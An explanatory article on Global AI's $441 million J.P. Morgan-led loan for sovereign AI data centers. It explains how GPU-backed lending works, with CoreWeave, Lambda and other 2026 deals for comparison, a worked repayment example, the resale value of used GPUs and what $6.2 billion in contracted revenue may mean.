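# Global AI's $441 million financing for sovereign AI infrastructure

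## The company and what it announced in August 2026

Global AI is a New York company that builds and runs data centers for artificial intelligence. It sells to governments and businesses that want computing hardware to themselves, with no connection to the internet and no other customers on the same machines. On 10 August 2026 Global AI (2026) announced that it had closed $441 million in financing, its first borrowing since it started in 2024. J.P. Morgan led and arranged the loan. Other lenders took part, but Global AI left them unnamed. (A listed company with almost the same name, Global AI Inc., is a separate business: Fintool's *Global AI (GLAI)* gives Darko Horvat as its founder and chief executive, with 96.6% of the votes.)

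According to Pulse 2.0's *Global AI Secures $441 Million J.P. Morgan-Led Financing To Expand Sovereign AI*, the debt is "senior secured", which means that these lenders are repaid before the company's other creditors and can seize pledged assets if the borrower stops paying. The bank that arranges such a loan negotiates the terms and then recruits other lenders to share it, so J.P. Morgan's own portion of the $441 million could be large or small. It's also unclear whether Global AI has received all the money, because Pulse 2.0 calls the loan a facility, and bankers use that word both for loans paid out at once and for loans drawn in stages.

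Chief executive Sami Issa said Global AI had $6.2 billion in contracted revenue, "including $1 billion in contracted revenues already built and delivered to customers". Contracted revenue is the total that customers have agreed to pay over the life of their contracts. Pulse 2.0 takes the $1 billion to be the value of contracts for infrastructure that Global AI has finished and handed over. On that reading, customers have the equipment but may have paid only a little of the $1 billion so far, and the other $5.2 billion depends on infrastructure that the company has yet to build or deliver.

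Global AI also expects to have 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, or MW) of capacity by 2029. Data center companies measure their size in electrical power because power limits how many chips they can run. In a release of 16 March 2026, Global AI (2026) had referred more specifically to 1 gigawatt of "critical capacity", meaning power for the computers themselves, by the end of 2029. The release gave 16 MW as the starting point.

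The revenue and capacity figures all come from the company. The loan makes them somewhat more credible, since J.P. Morgan presumably read the contracts before taking part in the deal. But the lenders need only enough good contracts to cover $441 million plus interest, so they could be comfortable with the loan while doubting much of the $6.2 billion.

### What Global AI did not disclose

The available accounts don't specify the interest rate, the maturity (the date by which the company must repay), the collateral (the assets pledged to the lenders) or the covenants (the borrower's promises about how it will run its finances while the debt is outstanding). They also don't specify how the money is split between the company's sites in Endicott, New York, and near Windsor, Colorado, or name the customers behind the $6.2 billion.

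The interest rate is probably the most informative of these, because it would show how risky the lenders thought the loan was. More is known about a loan to Lambda, another company that rents out AI chips. Lambda borrowed $926 million in 2026, also on a senior secured basis, to equip a single deployment for a customer with a strong credit rating. Pulse 2.0's *Lambda Secures $926 Million GPU Term Loan With Baa2 Investment-Grade Rating* puts the interest rate at three percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars. The lenders paid in 99.5% of the amount Lambda owes, a discount of about $4.6 million. Moody's rated the loan Baa2, the second-lowest step of investment grade. No such details are available for estimating the cost or risk of Global AI's loan, and Lambda's rate is no guide to it because so much depends on who the customer is.

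Companies often withhold details like these, so their absence isn't a sign of trouble. Nscale, another data center developer, arranged a $900 million credit line without disclosing the pricing, the maturity or whether it had pledged its chips or property as collateral. The Next Web's *Nscale closes a $900m revolving credit facility to fund its data-centre build-out* called the true cost of the deal "an open question". Lambda may have disclosed more partly because it was selling its loan to a wide group of investors, and the terms would have circulated among them anyway.

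The collateral is hard to guess. It could include chips, but only those Global AI owns. In a release of 3 December 2025, Global AI (2025) described itself as the owner and operator of its New York data center. In the same release, Issa spoke of building systems that HUMAIN, a Saudi state-backed AI company and Global AI's partner, could "fully trust, operate, and own". If some customers own their machines, the lenders would need other collateral for those projects, most likely the payments due under the contracts.

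### GPUs, racks and neoclouds

A business like this spends most of its money on graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed these chips to draw images on screens, which requires many simple calculations at the same time. Training and running AI models takes the same sort of arithmetic in enormous quantities, so GPUs now do most of it. Global AI uses GPUs made by Nvidia.

A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so its work has to be spread over many, which spend part of their time passing results to one another. Nvidia built the NVL72 rack for this purpose. It is a liquid-cooled cabinet in which 72 GPUs work as one system, and its successive generations are named GB200, GB300 and Vera Rubin. Global AI wrote in March 2026 that it was deploying "7000 GB300s". If that number counts individual GPUs, it is about 97 racks.

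Ordinary data centers aren't equipped to run these cabinets, and much of Global AI's pitch depends on that. In SiliconANGLE's *Inside GlobalAI’s bet on next-generation data centers* (2026), Issa said that 95% of the world's data centers run racks of 8 to 12 kilowatts, or perhaps 40, while Global AI was building for 150 and 250 and moving toward a megawatt. At 150 kilowatts, one cabinet draws about as much power as 125 average American homes. Air can't remove that much heat from so small a space, so the machines need liquid cooling, and an older building needs new plumbing and power equipment before it can house them. Issa also repeated an investor's remark that only 300 people in the world can build with GB300s at scale. That figure is secondhand, and Issa had a commercial interest in repeating it, but it is reasonable to say that chips are of little use to a company that can't power and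 cool them.

The GPU rental business grew out of a chip shortage. *Amid an A.I. Chip Shortage, the GPU Rental Market Is Booming* (2024) described how companies such as OpenAI and Meta were buying large numbers of GPUs, while startups had begun renting chips to everyone else for fixed periods. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the usual providers of computing power, together held 63% of the cloud market at the time. Young companies that mainly rent out GPU computing are now called neoclouds. Activant Capital, an investment firm, sees them as commodity sellers because they all offer the same Nvidia chips. They compete mainly on price for a given performance. The big clouds offer a wide range of machines across many regions, while a neocloud typically offers a handful of GPU server types, which keeps its overheads low and lets it operate on thinner margins.

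Whether Global AI is a neocloud depends on which part of that description matters. Issa would reject the word. "I keep telling everybody, we're not a cloud," Issa said in the SiliconANGLE interview, which appeared on 27 February 2026 and gave Issa's title as chief executive of "GlobalAI Cloud". Issa's objection is that cloud customers normally share a provider's buildings and networks, whereas Global AI's customers sign multiyear contracts for capacity that no one else can use. But less than three weeks later, the company was calling itself "the world's first sovereign AI hyperscaler", and a hyperscaler is a very large cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft. The phrase does not appear in its December 2025 release.

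Global AI's finances look much like a neocloud's, though the company prefers a different label. It has to commit money to Nvidia's chips, power and construction long before customers pay. The Next Web describes that delay as acute for anyone building AI data centers. A company can cover the gap by borrowing, which Global AI had not done before August 2026, or by selling more shares, which leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the business.

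### The founders and W3BCLOUD

John E. Kelly III, a co-founder of Global AI, is its chairman and chief technology officer, according to the December 2025 release. He spent nearly 40 years at IBM, and Data Center Map's *Global AI Endicott* credits him with creating Watson, the question-answering system that IBM made the center of its AI business in the 2010s. IBM began in Endicott, and Global AI now occupies the address of IBM's last premises there, which IBM gave up in October 2023.

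The RAISE Summit biography *Sami Issa* lists early posts at Intel, Broadcom, Texas Instruments and National Semiconductor, then a period as executive director at Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's state investment company. At Mubadala, Issa co-founded the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, sat on its board for eight years and helped lead an expansion that included a large factory in New York State. Issa also co-founded Cognit, a joint venture of Mubadala and IBM that built an Arabic AI platform on Watson. Both founders have therefore worked with Watson and on projects for governments or very large companies, which is relevant experience for a business that wants to sell to states.

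The conference biography leaves out the previous job most like Issa's present one, co-founding and running W3BCLOUD. The company was a joint venture between AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, and ConsenSys, a software company that works on the Ethereum blockchain. The December 2025 release calls W3BCLOUD a "GPU cloud platform", but at the time its backers described it as a venture to fill data centers with GPUs for blockchain work. In ConsenSys's announcement of a $20.5 million fundraising, Issa said that the venture would "build the compute infrastructure for the blockchain economy".

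On 1 August 2022, W3BCLOUD agreed to go public by merging with Social Leverage Acquisition Corp I, a SPAC. SPACs sell shares to the public before they have any business, keep the proceeds in a trust, and then look for a private company to merge with. Ropes & Gray, the SPAC's law firm, put the value of the combined company at $1.25 billion. The trust held $345 million. ConsenSys, the Korean company SK Inc. and others had committed another $40 million, and AMD had agreed to add $10 million.

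A SPAC's shareholders can redeem their shares for cash instead of taking part in a merger, so most of that money could be withdrawn. CoinDesk's *Ethereum Builder ConsenSys and AMD SPAC Plows on Despite 95% of Shares* (2023) reported that the holders of 95% of the shares had chosen to do so by January 2023. That would have left only about $17 million of the $345 million. The two companies continued with the merger until 22 September 2023, when they called it off, citing market conditions. Marvin (2023), in *Social Leverage Acquisition Corp I (SLAC) and W3BCLOUD Mutually Terminate Deal*, took this to mean both the state of the capital markets and W3BCLOUD's place in the blockchain sector, which had been through a bad 18 months. The Currency's *An ethereal deal* traces the plan's end to a liquidation in Dublin, where W3BCLOUD was based, and Dealroom's *W3BCLOUD* lists the company as closed and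 AMD and ConsenSys as having exited.

W3BCLOUD's history probably should not count much against Global AI. Nothing in these accounts suggests that W3BCLOUD ran its data centers badly. It planned to build on a large scale, but the investors who were supposed to pay for this withdrew while the market was weak. Global AI has closed its loan, and it says that its customers have already signed. But the two businesses share a weakness, because each installed expensive chips to serve one fast-growing kind of demand. For W3BCLOUD that was blockchain, and on Marvin's count of 18 bad months, the sector was already in trouble when the company announced its merger. Lenders to Global AI would want to know how firmly the AI contracts bind its customers if the AI sector has a similar downturn.

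### Nvidia's stake and the timeline

Nvidia appears to be a shareholder in Global AI as well as its supplier. The December 2025 release mentions that Nvidia had joined the company's "recent fundraising round". The release does not use the word "equity", but Global AI calls the August 2026 loan its first debt, so the earlier round must have been a sale of shares or something close to shares. The available accounts do not give the size of the round, the amount Nvidia put in, the valuation or the other investors.

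Shareholders lose their money before lenders do, so equity protects the lenders. Because the amount of equity is undisclosed, outsiders can't tell how much protection the lenders have. Nvidia's investment may make it easier for Global AI to get new chips early. But it is weaker evidence that the business is sound than the same investment from a pension fund would be, because Nvidia earns money whenever Global AI buys racks, and some of what it invests may return to it as sales.

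Commenting on the loan, Issa said the company was "significantly accelerating" its capital-raising efforts, which suggests more fundraising was on the way. The main dates so far are listed below.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Global AI starts up. |
| 3 December 2025 | Global AI discloses Nvidia's investment and the partnership with HUMAIN. Its New York data center already has GB200 racks, and the first GB300 racks have arrived. |
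| 27 February 2026 | Issa tells SiliconANGLE that both generations are running and that Vera Rubin is due in April. |
| 16 March 2026 | Global AI announces that it has completed its GB300 deployment at Endicott and plans to install Vera Rubin racks across its American sites. |
| 10 August 2026 | Global AI announces the $441 million loan. |
| End of December 2026 | The company's own deadline for reaching 100 MW, set in March. |

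## How a loan secured on AI hardware works

A company that needs GPUs can sell shares, borrow, or rent the machines. Unlike money from shareholders, a loan has to be repaid in fixed sums on fixed dates. Global AI's loan is senior secured, so its lenders have priority over other creditors and hold a lien, a legal claim on the pledged assets. A lien is worth no more than those assets, so anyone lending to a company like Global AI has to guess what AI hardware will be worth after a few years of use.

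### Bonds, project finance and leases

CoreWeave, a listed neocloud, has to publish details of its borrowing, which includes both secured and unsecured debt. In a filing of May 2025, it described new notes as "general senior unsecured obligations of the Company". The buyers of those notes have a claim on CoreWeave as a whole but not on any particular chip. Investors sometimes want much higher interest for lending without collateral. The German market report *CoreWeave nimmt günstigen 4 Milliarden-Kredit auf* (2026) put the yield on CoreWeave's bonds at about 16% in November 2026, when the company was also taking out a much cheaper loan against its chips.

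In project finance, the borrower is a new company that owns a single project, such as one data center. Lenders rely on the income from that project and usually can't pursue the developer's other assets. Such loans typically cover 60% to 80% of the project's cost, according to The Information. Developers who want to put in less of their own money have turned to Rule 144A bonds, which banks resell to large institutions without registering them for sale to the public. David de Boltz, a managing director at JPMorgan, said some of these bonds had covered 90% to 95% of a project's cost. Data center developers and neoclouds sold $71.9 billion of Rule 144A bonds between May 2025 and the summer of 2026. The buyers may see only the finances of the subsidiary that issued the bonds, but they are reassured by the tenant, which is often a hyperscaler or a leading AI lab.

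In a lease, the financier owns the chips from the start and the user pays rent, so there is no collateral to seize. The largest recent example is SpaceX's lease of up to $51.3 billion of GPUs from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports the terms from SpaceX's filing of 4 December. SpaceX pays 15% of the cost up front and the rest over 19 quarters, at a fixed rate that averages about 8.28%.

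In a GPU-backed loan, the lenders have a lien, as in any secured loan, and they usually lend to a separate company, as in project finance. But they want their money back in about five years, because chips age much faster than buildings or power stations.

### From the first drawing to a default

Global AI hasn't disclosed the structure of its loan, so CoreWeave's loans are the best available guide to the usual arrangement. CoreWeave calls them delayed draw term loan (DDTL) facilities and numbers them, from DDTL 1.0 in July 2023 to DDTL 5.5 in August 2026.

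CoreWeave first sets up a separate company to borrow the money. For DDTL 5.0, that company was CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC. In this kind of arrangement, the separate company holds the GPUs and the customer contracts, so the parent's other creditors can't reach them. The new lenders have no claim on the rest of the parent's business unless the parent guarantees the loan. CoreWeave guaranteed DDTL 5.5 but not DDTL 4.0, an $8.5 billion loan from March 2026, so the DDTL 4.0 lenders can turn to the parent only under a few customary exceptions.

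The borrowing company then pledges its assets. The lenders of DDTL 3.0 had a claim on all the assets of one subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co VII, according to *CoreWeave closes US$2.6 billion loan for OpenAI commitment* (Marray, 2025). The collateral for DDTL 4.0 combined chips and a customer contract. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) valued the Meta contracts behind that loan at $19 billion or more. Parent companies commonly pledge their shares in the borrower as well, which lets lenders take over the whole company, including its contracts, while the machines keep running.

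The customer contracts are probably a more important part of the collateral than the chips. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the credit agreements of three companies that rent out GPUs: CoreWeave, Nscale and IREN. In all three, how much the company can borrow depends on its contracted revenue and coverage ratios. The agreements also forbid the companies to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Bans on selling collateral are normal, so the borrowing limit is better evidence that these lenders expect to be repaid from customers' payments rather than from selling used chips.

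Lenders usually advance less than the full price of the hardware. Under CoreWeave's DDTL 5.5, for example, they lend 70% of a defined GPU cost, and CoreWeave must provide the other 30%. If the chips lose value, that 30% absorbs the first part of the loss.

The borrower takes the money in stages. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers* explains that each stage typically follows an agreed milestone in construction or equipment buying. CoreWeave's DDTL 4.0 started with about $7.5 billion available, and The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026) reported that the limit would rise to $8.5 billion as the assets "reach stabilization". The credit agreement for DDTL 5.0, which CoreWeave filed with the US securities regulator, includes standard forms for requesting money and for certifying that the borrower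 is complying with its terms. Borrowing in stages saves the borrower from paying interest on money it doesn't need yet and gives the lenders a chance to stop lending if the project goes wrong early.

Once the machines are running, the borrower repays the loan from customers' payments. Typically, these go into an account that the lenders control. The money covers running costs first, then interest and principal, and the parent company gets what is left. CoreWeave repays its DDTL 5.0 loan monthly, from November 2026 to May 2031.

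Lenders check whether the income is sufficient with the debt-service coverage ratio:

*coverage ratio = cash left after running costs ÷ interest and principal due in the same period*

At a ratio of 1.0, the borrower has just enough cash to make its payments. At 1.3, its cash could fall by 23% before it could no longer cover them. Loan agreements often set a minimum ratio, and a borrower that drops below it may have to keep cash in the account instead of passing it to the parent. An amendment to one of CoreWeave's credit agreements, available from Boardroom Alpha, defines another measure, a "Contract Realization Ratio" that starts from the amounts CoreWeave has billed and received.

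A borrower defaults if it misses a payment or breaks certain other promises. The lenders can then demand the whole debt at once and enforce their claim on the collateral. For AI hardware, that may mean renting it out. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion debt deal of June 2025 for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. If xAI defaults, its lenders have the right to take over Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis, and rent it to other AI companies until they have recovered their money.

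The interest rates on CoreWeave's loans give some idea of how much lenders value each protection. Cape Fear Advisors put the effective rate on DDTL 4.0, which relies on Meta's contract, at 7%. The loans that CoreWeave guarantees cost it 9% to 11%, except the 2023 loan, which cost 15%. So lenders charge less when they rely on Meta alone than when they also have CoreWeave's guarantee. CoreWeave's unsecured notes cost it 9% to 10% by the same measure, about the same as some of its secured loans, so the lien on the chips doesn't seem to have lowered the rate much unless the loan also had a very strong customer behind it. Lenders charge Fermi, a developer whose only tenant document is a non-binding letter of intent, between 12.3% and 16.9%, even though they have power equipment as collateral.

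### A worked example

Suppose that Global AI drew all $441 million at once, at 9% a year, and had to repay it in five equal annual payments. All of these terms are assumptions. The 9% is the effective rate on DDTL 5.0, and five years is close to CoreWeave's repayment periods. The standard formula for a loan with equal payments gives:

*annual payment = $441 million × 0.09 ÷ (1 − 1.09⁻⁵) ≈ $113 million*

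Global AI would pay about $567 million over five years, including $126 million in interest. If its lenders required a coverage ratio of 1.3, the company would need about $147 million a year in customer revenue after running costs.

If the loan covered 80% of the chips' price, the chips cost $551 million. The table compares the debt at the end of each year with the chips' value, assuming they lose one-sixth of their original price every year. CoreWeave uses the same six-year life for its equipment in its accounts.

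| End of year | Still owed | Debt as a share of the chips' original price | Chips' value on a six-year schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $367 million | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | $287 million | 52% | 67% |
| 3 | $199 million | 36% | 50% |
| 4 | $104 million | 19% | 33% |
| 5 | $0 | 0% | 17% |

If Global AI defaulted just after its third payment, the lenders would need to sell the chips for about 36% of their original price to recover what they were owed. If the chips' value followed the accounting schedule, they would sell for 50%, comfortably more than the lenders needed. If the chips instead lost a constant percentage of their value each year, a default in the second year would be slightly riskier for the lenders than one in the third, because so much of the debt would still be outstanding. The lenders could recover everything at any of these dates if the chips lost up to about 28% a year, but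 a faster decline would leave them with a shortfall at the end of the second year.

If the lenders were more cautious and advanced only 70% of the price, as in DDTL 5.5, the same $441 million would be secured by $630 million of chips. The amount owed after three years would be 32% of the chips' original price.

### What used GPUs are worth

Accounting schedules are a poor guide to resale prices. In 2023, CoreWeave lengthened the assumed life of its equipment from five years to six, citing improvements in hardware, software and data center design. The change reduces the depreciation expense it reports each year. Cape Fear Advisors found that CoreWeave's lenders had negotiated a similar schedule, with six years of straight-line depreciation on the GPUs and no residual value. But the lenders also want repayment in about four and a half years, so they don't rely on the last year and a half of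 the GPUs' assumed life.

Rental prices are slightly better evidence. *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026) cites an index from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which spot rents for the H100, an older Nvidia GPU, fell by about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. If resale values had followed rents, chips bought at the start would have kept 43% of their price after roughly two years. In the example above, the lenders would need 52% to be repaid in full, so they would lose about $50 million. With the 70% loan, they would lose about $16 million.

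The fall in rents could overstate the loss in value, because a severe shortage had made rents unusually high in 2023. It could also understate the loss, because a two-year-old chip has fewer years of rent ahead of it and its price can therefore fall faster than its current rent.

Current rents are an uncertain guide to the value of the collateral. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A lender who relied on advertised prices could overvalue its collateral by almost 30%. Still, the H100 was earning rental income several years after its launch. The closest match for the chips Global AI has been installing is the B300, the GPU generation in GB300 racks. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put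 its price at $10.85 an hour on 28 November, down 5.7% in a week when prices for the H100 and the slightly older B200 rose. Nobody has three years of price history for the B300, so any estimate of its value in 2029 is an extrapolation from older chips.

Another difficulty is that lenders would rarely be selling loose chips. Cape Fear Advisors argues that owners almost never move an installed rack, because halls with power, cooling and network connections are scarce and removing the rack would mean giving up that space. When a contract ends, the owner rents the rack to the same customer or a new one at a new price. That price will be at least the cost of keeping the rack running and at most what the customer would pay to supply its own computing. The upper limit could be low for a customer like Microsoft, which builds its own data centers.

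A lender that took over a cluster would also need people to run it. McNulty puts the failure rate of modern data center GPUs at roughly 9% a year and argues that a cluster's value depends on its configuration, its current performance and the staff who know its quirks. Lenders can't see most of this from outside. Global AI's lenders could also have trouble getting access, since a government that wants an isolated system may not want a bank's contractors working on it.

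None of this is a problem for the lenders as long as the customer keeps paying for the full length of the loan. CoreWeave's earlier loans relied on contracts that lasted until the debt was due, but DDTL 5.5 was designed to finance shorter ones. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that the loan runs for about five years while the contracts average about three. In the worked example, $199 million would still be outstanding when three-year contracts ended. Global AI would need new customers who together paid $113 million a year after running costs, about a fifth of the chips' original price, for two more years. If the original contracts had given a coverage ratio of 1.3, it could accept up to 23% less cash than before and still meet that figure, but a drop in rents like the H100's would be far too large.

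### Who pays in the deals of 2026

On 10 August 2026, the day Global AI announced its loan, CoreWeave closed DDTL 5.5 and Nvidia announced its $500 billion financing partnerships. J.P. Morgan was a lead arranger of both the Global AI and CoreWeave loans. Investors set the price of Lambda's first August loan two days later. These deals have different legal forms, but the most useful way to compare them is by the companies whose payments will repay the debt.

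| Borrower | Amount | Form | Who ultimately pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI | $441 million | Senior secured loan | Customers it has not named |
| Lambda | $917 million at first, $926 million at closing | Senior secured term loan | Nvidia |
| Lambda | About $1 billion | Short-dated private debt | Microsoft |
| Nebius | $775 million | Debt secured on its GPUs | Largely Microsoft |
| Nscale (Norway) | $790 million | Project finance | Users of the Narvik site, unnamed |
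| Core42 | $550 million | Two trade finance facilities | Business, government and large cloud customers, unnamed |
| Zankore | $3.1 billion | Senior term loan | American fintech customers, with Nvidia as a possible backstop |
| Nvidia's partners | More than $500 billion intended | Bonds and private debt | Companies that lease the chips, with some support from Nvidia |

Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised the banks on Lambda's first August loan, described the customer only as an "investment-grade offtaker". The Next Web's *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (2026) identified the customer as Nvidia, which is also an investor in Lambda. Nvidia sells Lambda the chips, which Lambda buys with the lenders' money, and then pays Lambda to use them. JPMorgan arranged Lambda's second loan, to buy GPUs that Microsoft will lease. Microsoft gets the computing power without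 taking on the debt, and Lambda's lenders depend more on Microsoft's payments than on Lambda's success.

Nebius, an Amsterdam-based neocloud, similarly depends on its anchor customer, Microsoft, with which it has a five-year contract worth $19.4 billion. The $775 million was Nebius's first secured debt. The company has said it could borrow against a total of about $40 billion of contracts.

Nscale's deal is closer to traditional infrastructure lending. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) describes a $725 million term loan and a $65 million revolving facility that Nscale can repay and draw again. The money will help develop a 108 MW data center at Narvik. One of the lenders is Export Finance Norway, a state agency, so the Norwegian government bears some of the risk. The agreement also allows for up to $790 million more, which no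 lender has committed to provide.

Core42's business is probably the most similar to Global AI's. It is part of G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, and also sells "sovereign" AI infrastructure. But it borrowed from one bank, HSBC, in two facilities of $240 million and $310 million. Trade finance normally pays for goods between purchase and use, and is often shorter than a term loan. Data Centre Solutions' *Core42 raises $550 million to scale global AI infrastructure* links the financing to "long-term contracted demand" but doesn't name the customers.

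The loan to Zankore, a new Indonesian AI infrastructure company, is the one in trouble. Mayer Brown (2026), counsel to the lenders, named Citigroup, ING, Natixis, Qatar National Bank and United Overseas Bank as the underwriters. Underwriters promise the whole sum and then try to sell parts of it to other lenders. Faisal (2026), in *Banks Balk at $3.1 Billion Nvidia-Backed AI Chip Loan as Syndication Stalls*, reported that the five had missed their end-of-October target for selling it. Nvidia had agreed to buy any computing capacity that Zankore couldn't sell, up to 100 MW for six years, but on 3 December Hindustan Times' *$3.1 billion AI chip loan backed by Nvidia stalls amid scrutiny* (2026) reported that the two sides had still not settled the terms.

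Export controls are another obstacle. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reported in *英伟达31亿AI芯片贷款销售遇阻 背书仍未敲定* (2026) that the lead banks need permission from the US Bureau of Industry and Security before they can continue. The loan runs for five years at 3.3 percentage points above SOFR, only slightly more than Lambda pays on its first August loan. That rate was presumably set on the assumption that Nvidia's promise would be in place. An outside lender would also want to know who the customers are, because CFi.CN reported that the computing would serve American financial technology companies, while Mayer Brown in September described customers across Indonesia and Southeast Asia.

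Nvidia's $500 billion partnerships with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR would extend this kind of support to a much larger market. Brush, King and Gillespie (2026), in *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment*, described a plan in which special-purpose companies would issue debt, sometimes tens of billions of dollars at a time, with computing power as collateral. They would then lease the computing to Nvidia's customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that all the money would come from third parties, but also that Nvidia might provide some financing support for "up to 25% of an opportunity". Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026) noted that these were agreements in principle, so the $500 billion is an ambition that Nvidia's customers cannot yet draw on. Many deals already in progress may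 count toward it.

### The debate over AI debt

Supporters of this lending can argue that the market has matured a lot since 2023. Moody's rated DDTL 4.0 A3, two steps above Lambda's loan. Latham & Watkins (2026) called DDTL 4.0 the first investment-grade financing secured on this kind of hardware and a customer contract. John Medina of Moody's said in August 2025 that lenders saw the big technology companies' need for capital as "the next long-term infrastructure asset". Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, promised "high credit quality" when announcing the partnership with Nvidia, and de Boltz said that investors in data center bonds had earned 10% to 11% in the first part of 2026. Fink and de Boltz work for firms that profit from these deals, but the investors who bought the debt were risking their clients' money.

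A closed loan is some evidence that professional lenders have examined a company and found that they can measure its risks. The loans are short, the borrowers contribute some of the cost, and the lenders look closely at who the customer is. But a good rating on a loan like DDTL 4.0 depends more on Meta than on CoreWeave, because lenders can safely lend to a mediocre company if a rich customer has signed a firm contract to pay for what the company is building.

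Critics are more worried about what happens if many of these loans go bad together. In *Credit fuels the AI boom — and fears of a bubble* (Joshua and Fishlow, 2025), Ruth Yang of S&P Global Ratings observed that lenders were financing data centers for 20 to 30 years without knowing what the technology would look like in five. Her point applies less to five-year chip loans. Daniel Sorid of Citigroup compared the boom with the early 2000s, when telecom companies borrowed and built too much. Feeley argues more specifically that borrowers whose income all depends on the price of computing will be unable to refinance, because their GPUs lose value faster than they repay their loans. In the worked example, this would be true after two years if GPU values fell as H100 rents did, but not if they fell on a six-year schedule, so his argument depends heavily on how quickly the newest chips lose value.

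The small number of customers is a separate weakness, and the evidence for it is stronger. Microsoft provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. In the first half of 2026, CoreWeave's largest customer, which it no longer names, accounted for 40%. Lambda's second loan and Nebius's business also rely on Microsoft as a customer. A lender could therefore lend to several neoclouds and still depend on one company's demand for computing.

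Nvidia's part in the financing raises a similar concern. Felix Wang of Hedgeye Risk Management said the $500 billion plan made Nvidia's products cheaper without really cutting GPU prices, but left future demand more sensitive to credit conditions. If AI spending fell, Nvidia would sell fewer chips just as borrowers called on its guarantees. Zankore's troubles are an early example of this connection, although export controls are a large part of the cause. S&P has said it may lower Nvidia's AA rating over management and governance issues, and a downgrade would weaken every loan that relies on Nvidia's promises.

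The European Central Bank also warned in May 2026 about private credit's "opaque valuation practices and limited liquidity". In June the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that a collapse in AI investment could disrupt credit markets on the scale of 2008. It added that poor disclosure made it hard to tell whether borrowers had pledged the same asset twice. Outsiders can't rule that out for a loan like Global AI's, though a bank with J.P. Morgan's experience would certainly check.

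Lenders grew more cautious in the autumn. In October, Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reported that Nebius had taken a 364-day loan from Citi while it waited for the market in riskier bonds to reopen, so it will soon have to borrow again. In November, Ehsan's *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (2026) described an unnamed seller's attempt to sell about a dozen data center loans. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026) summarized a Reuters report that banks were tightening terms even when a large technology company guaranteed repayment. Musk said that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial income from outside AI data centers.

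Musk was exaggerating. In late November, Eastmoney's *CoreWeave的合作银行将于下周出售一笔规模45亿美元、依托Meta合同的贷款* (2026) reported that CoreWeave's banks were about to sell a $4.5 billion loan backed by another Meta contract. Lenders were evidently still willing to finance a neocloud with a creditworthy customer. Global AI borrowed in August, before the market tightened, so its loan is weaker evidence of what lenders would offer now. If it needs more debt to build the rest of its planned capacity, the terms will probably depend on whether its unnamed customers are as creditworthy as Meta.

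## What $6.2 billion in contracted revenue means

Global AI will probably repay its lenders with money from customers, and the $6.2 billion figure is the main public evidence about those customers. Accounting rules don't define contracted revenue, so each company decides which contracts to include and whether to subtract what it has already earned.

### Contracted revenue and related measures

Suppose a customer agrees to rent a GPU cluster for five years at $200 million a year, and the cluster has been running for six months. Different measures of this contract's revenue give very different figures.

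| Measure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted revenue | $1 billion | Everything the customer has agreed to pay |
| Recognized revenue | $100 million | Payment for the six months of service already provided |
| Remaining performance obligations | $900 million | The part of the contract that the provider has yet to earn |
| Annual recurring revenue | $200 million | One year's payments at the current rate |

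Recognized revenue is the sales figure in a company's accounts. A company that rents out computing records this revenue month by month as it provides the service, not when it signs a contract or installs the racks.

Remaining performance obligations are the closest official equivalent to contracted revenue. Listed American companies report them in the notes to their accounts, which auditors check every year. Under the accounting rules, if a customer can leave after two years without a substantial penalty, the provider generally has to count only the first two years of a five-year contract. Global AI is a private company and doesn't have to publish this measure, so its $6.2 billion could be well above what an auditor would accept for the same contracts.

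Annual recurring revenue is easy to confuse with contracted revenue because some companies combine the two terms. Dina (2026) reported in *GMI Cloud raises $668m to expand AI compute* that GMI Cloud, a California company that rents out GPUs, had more than $600 million in "contracted annual recurring revenue". This is one year's revenue from signed contracts, including contracts for machines that aren't running yet. It had grown more than ninefold since the end of 2025, while revenue from machines already in use had grown about half as much, so GMI was signing contracts faster than it could bring machines online. GMI's new credit facility was $445 million, almost the same size as Global AI's loan. But we can't compare GMI's $600 million with Global AI's $6.2 billion unless we know how long Global AI's contracts last. If they average five years, Global AI has signed about $1.24 billion a year,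 about twice as much as GMI. If they average ten years, the two companies have signed about the same amount per year.

Even one company's annual revenue can depend heavily on how it is defined. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes an October 2026 report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, a few weeks after a figure of about $70 billion had circulated. OpenAI leaves out sales through cloud partners and Anthropic includes them, so investors had raised OpenAI's figure to make the two comparable. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% on the day of the report.

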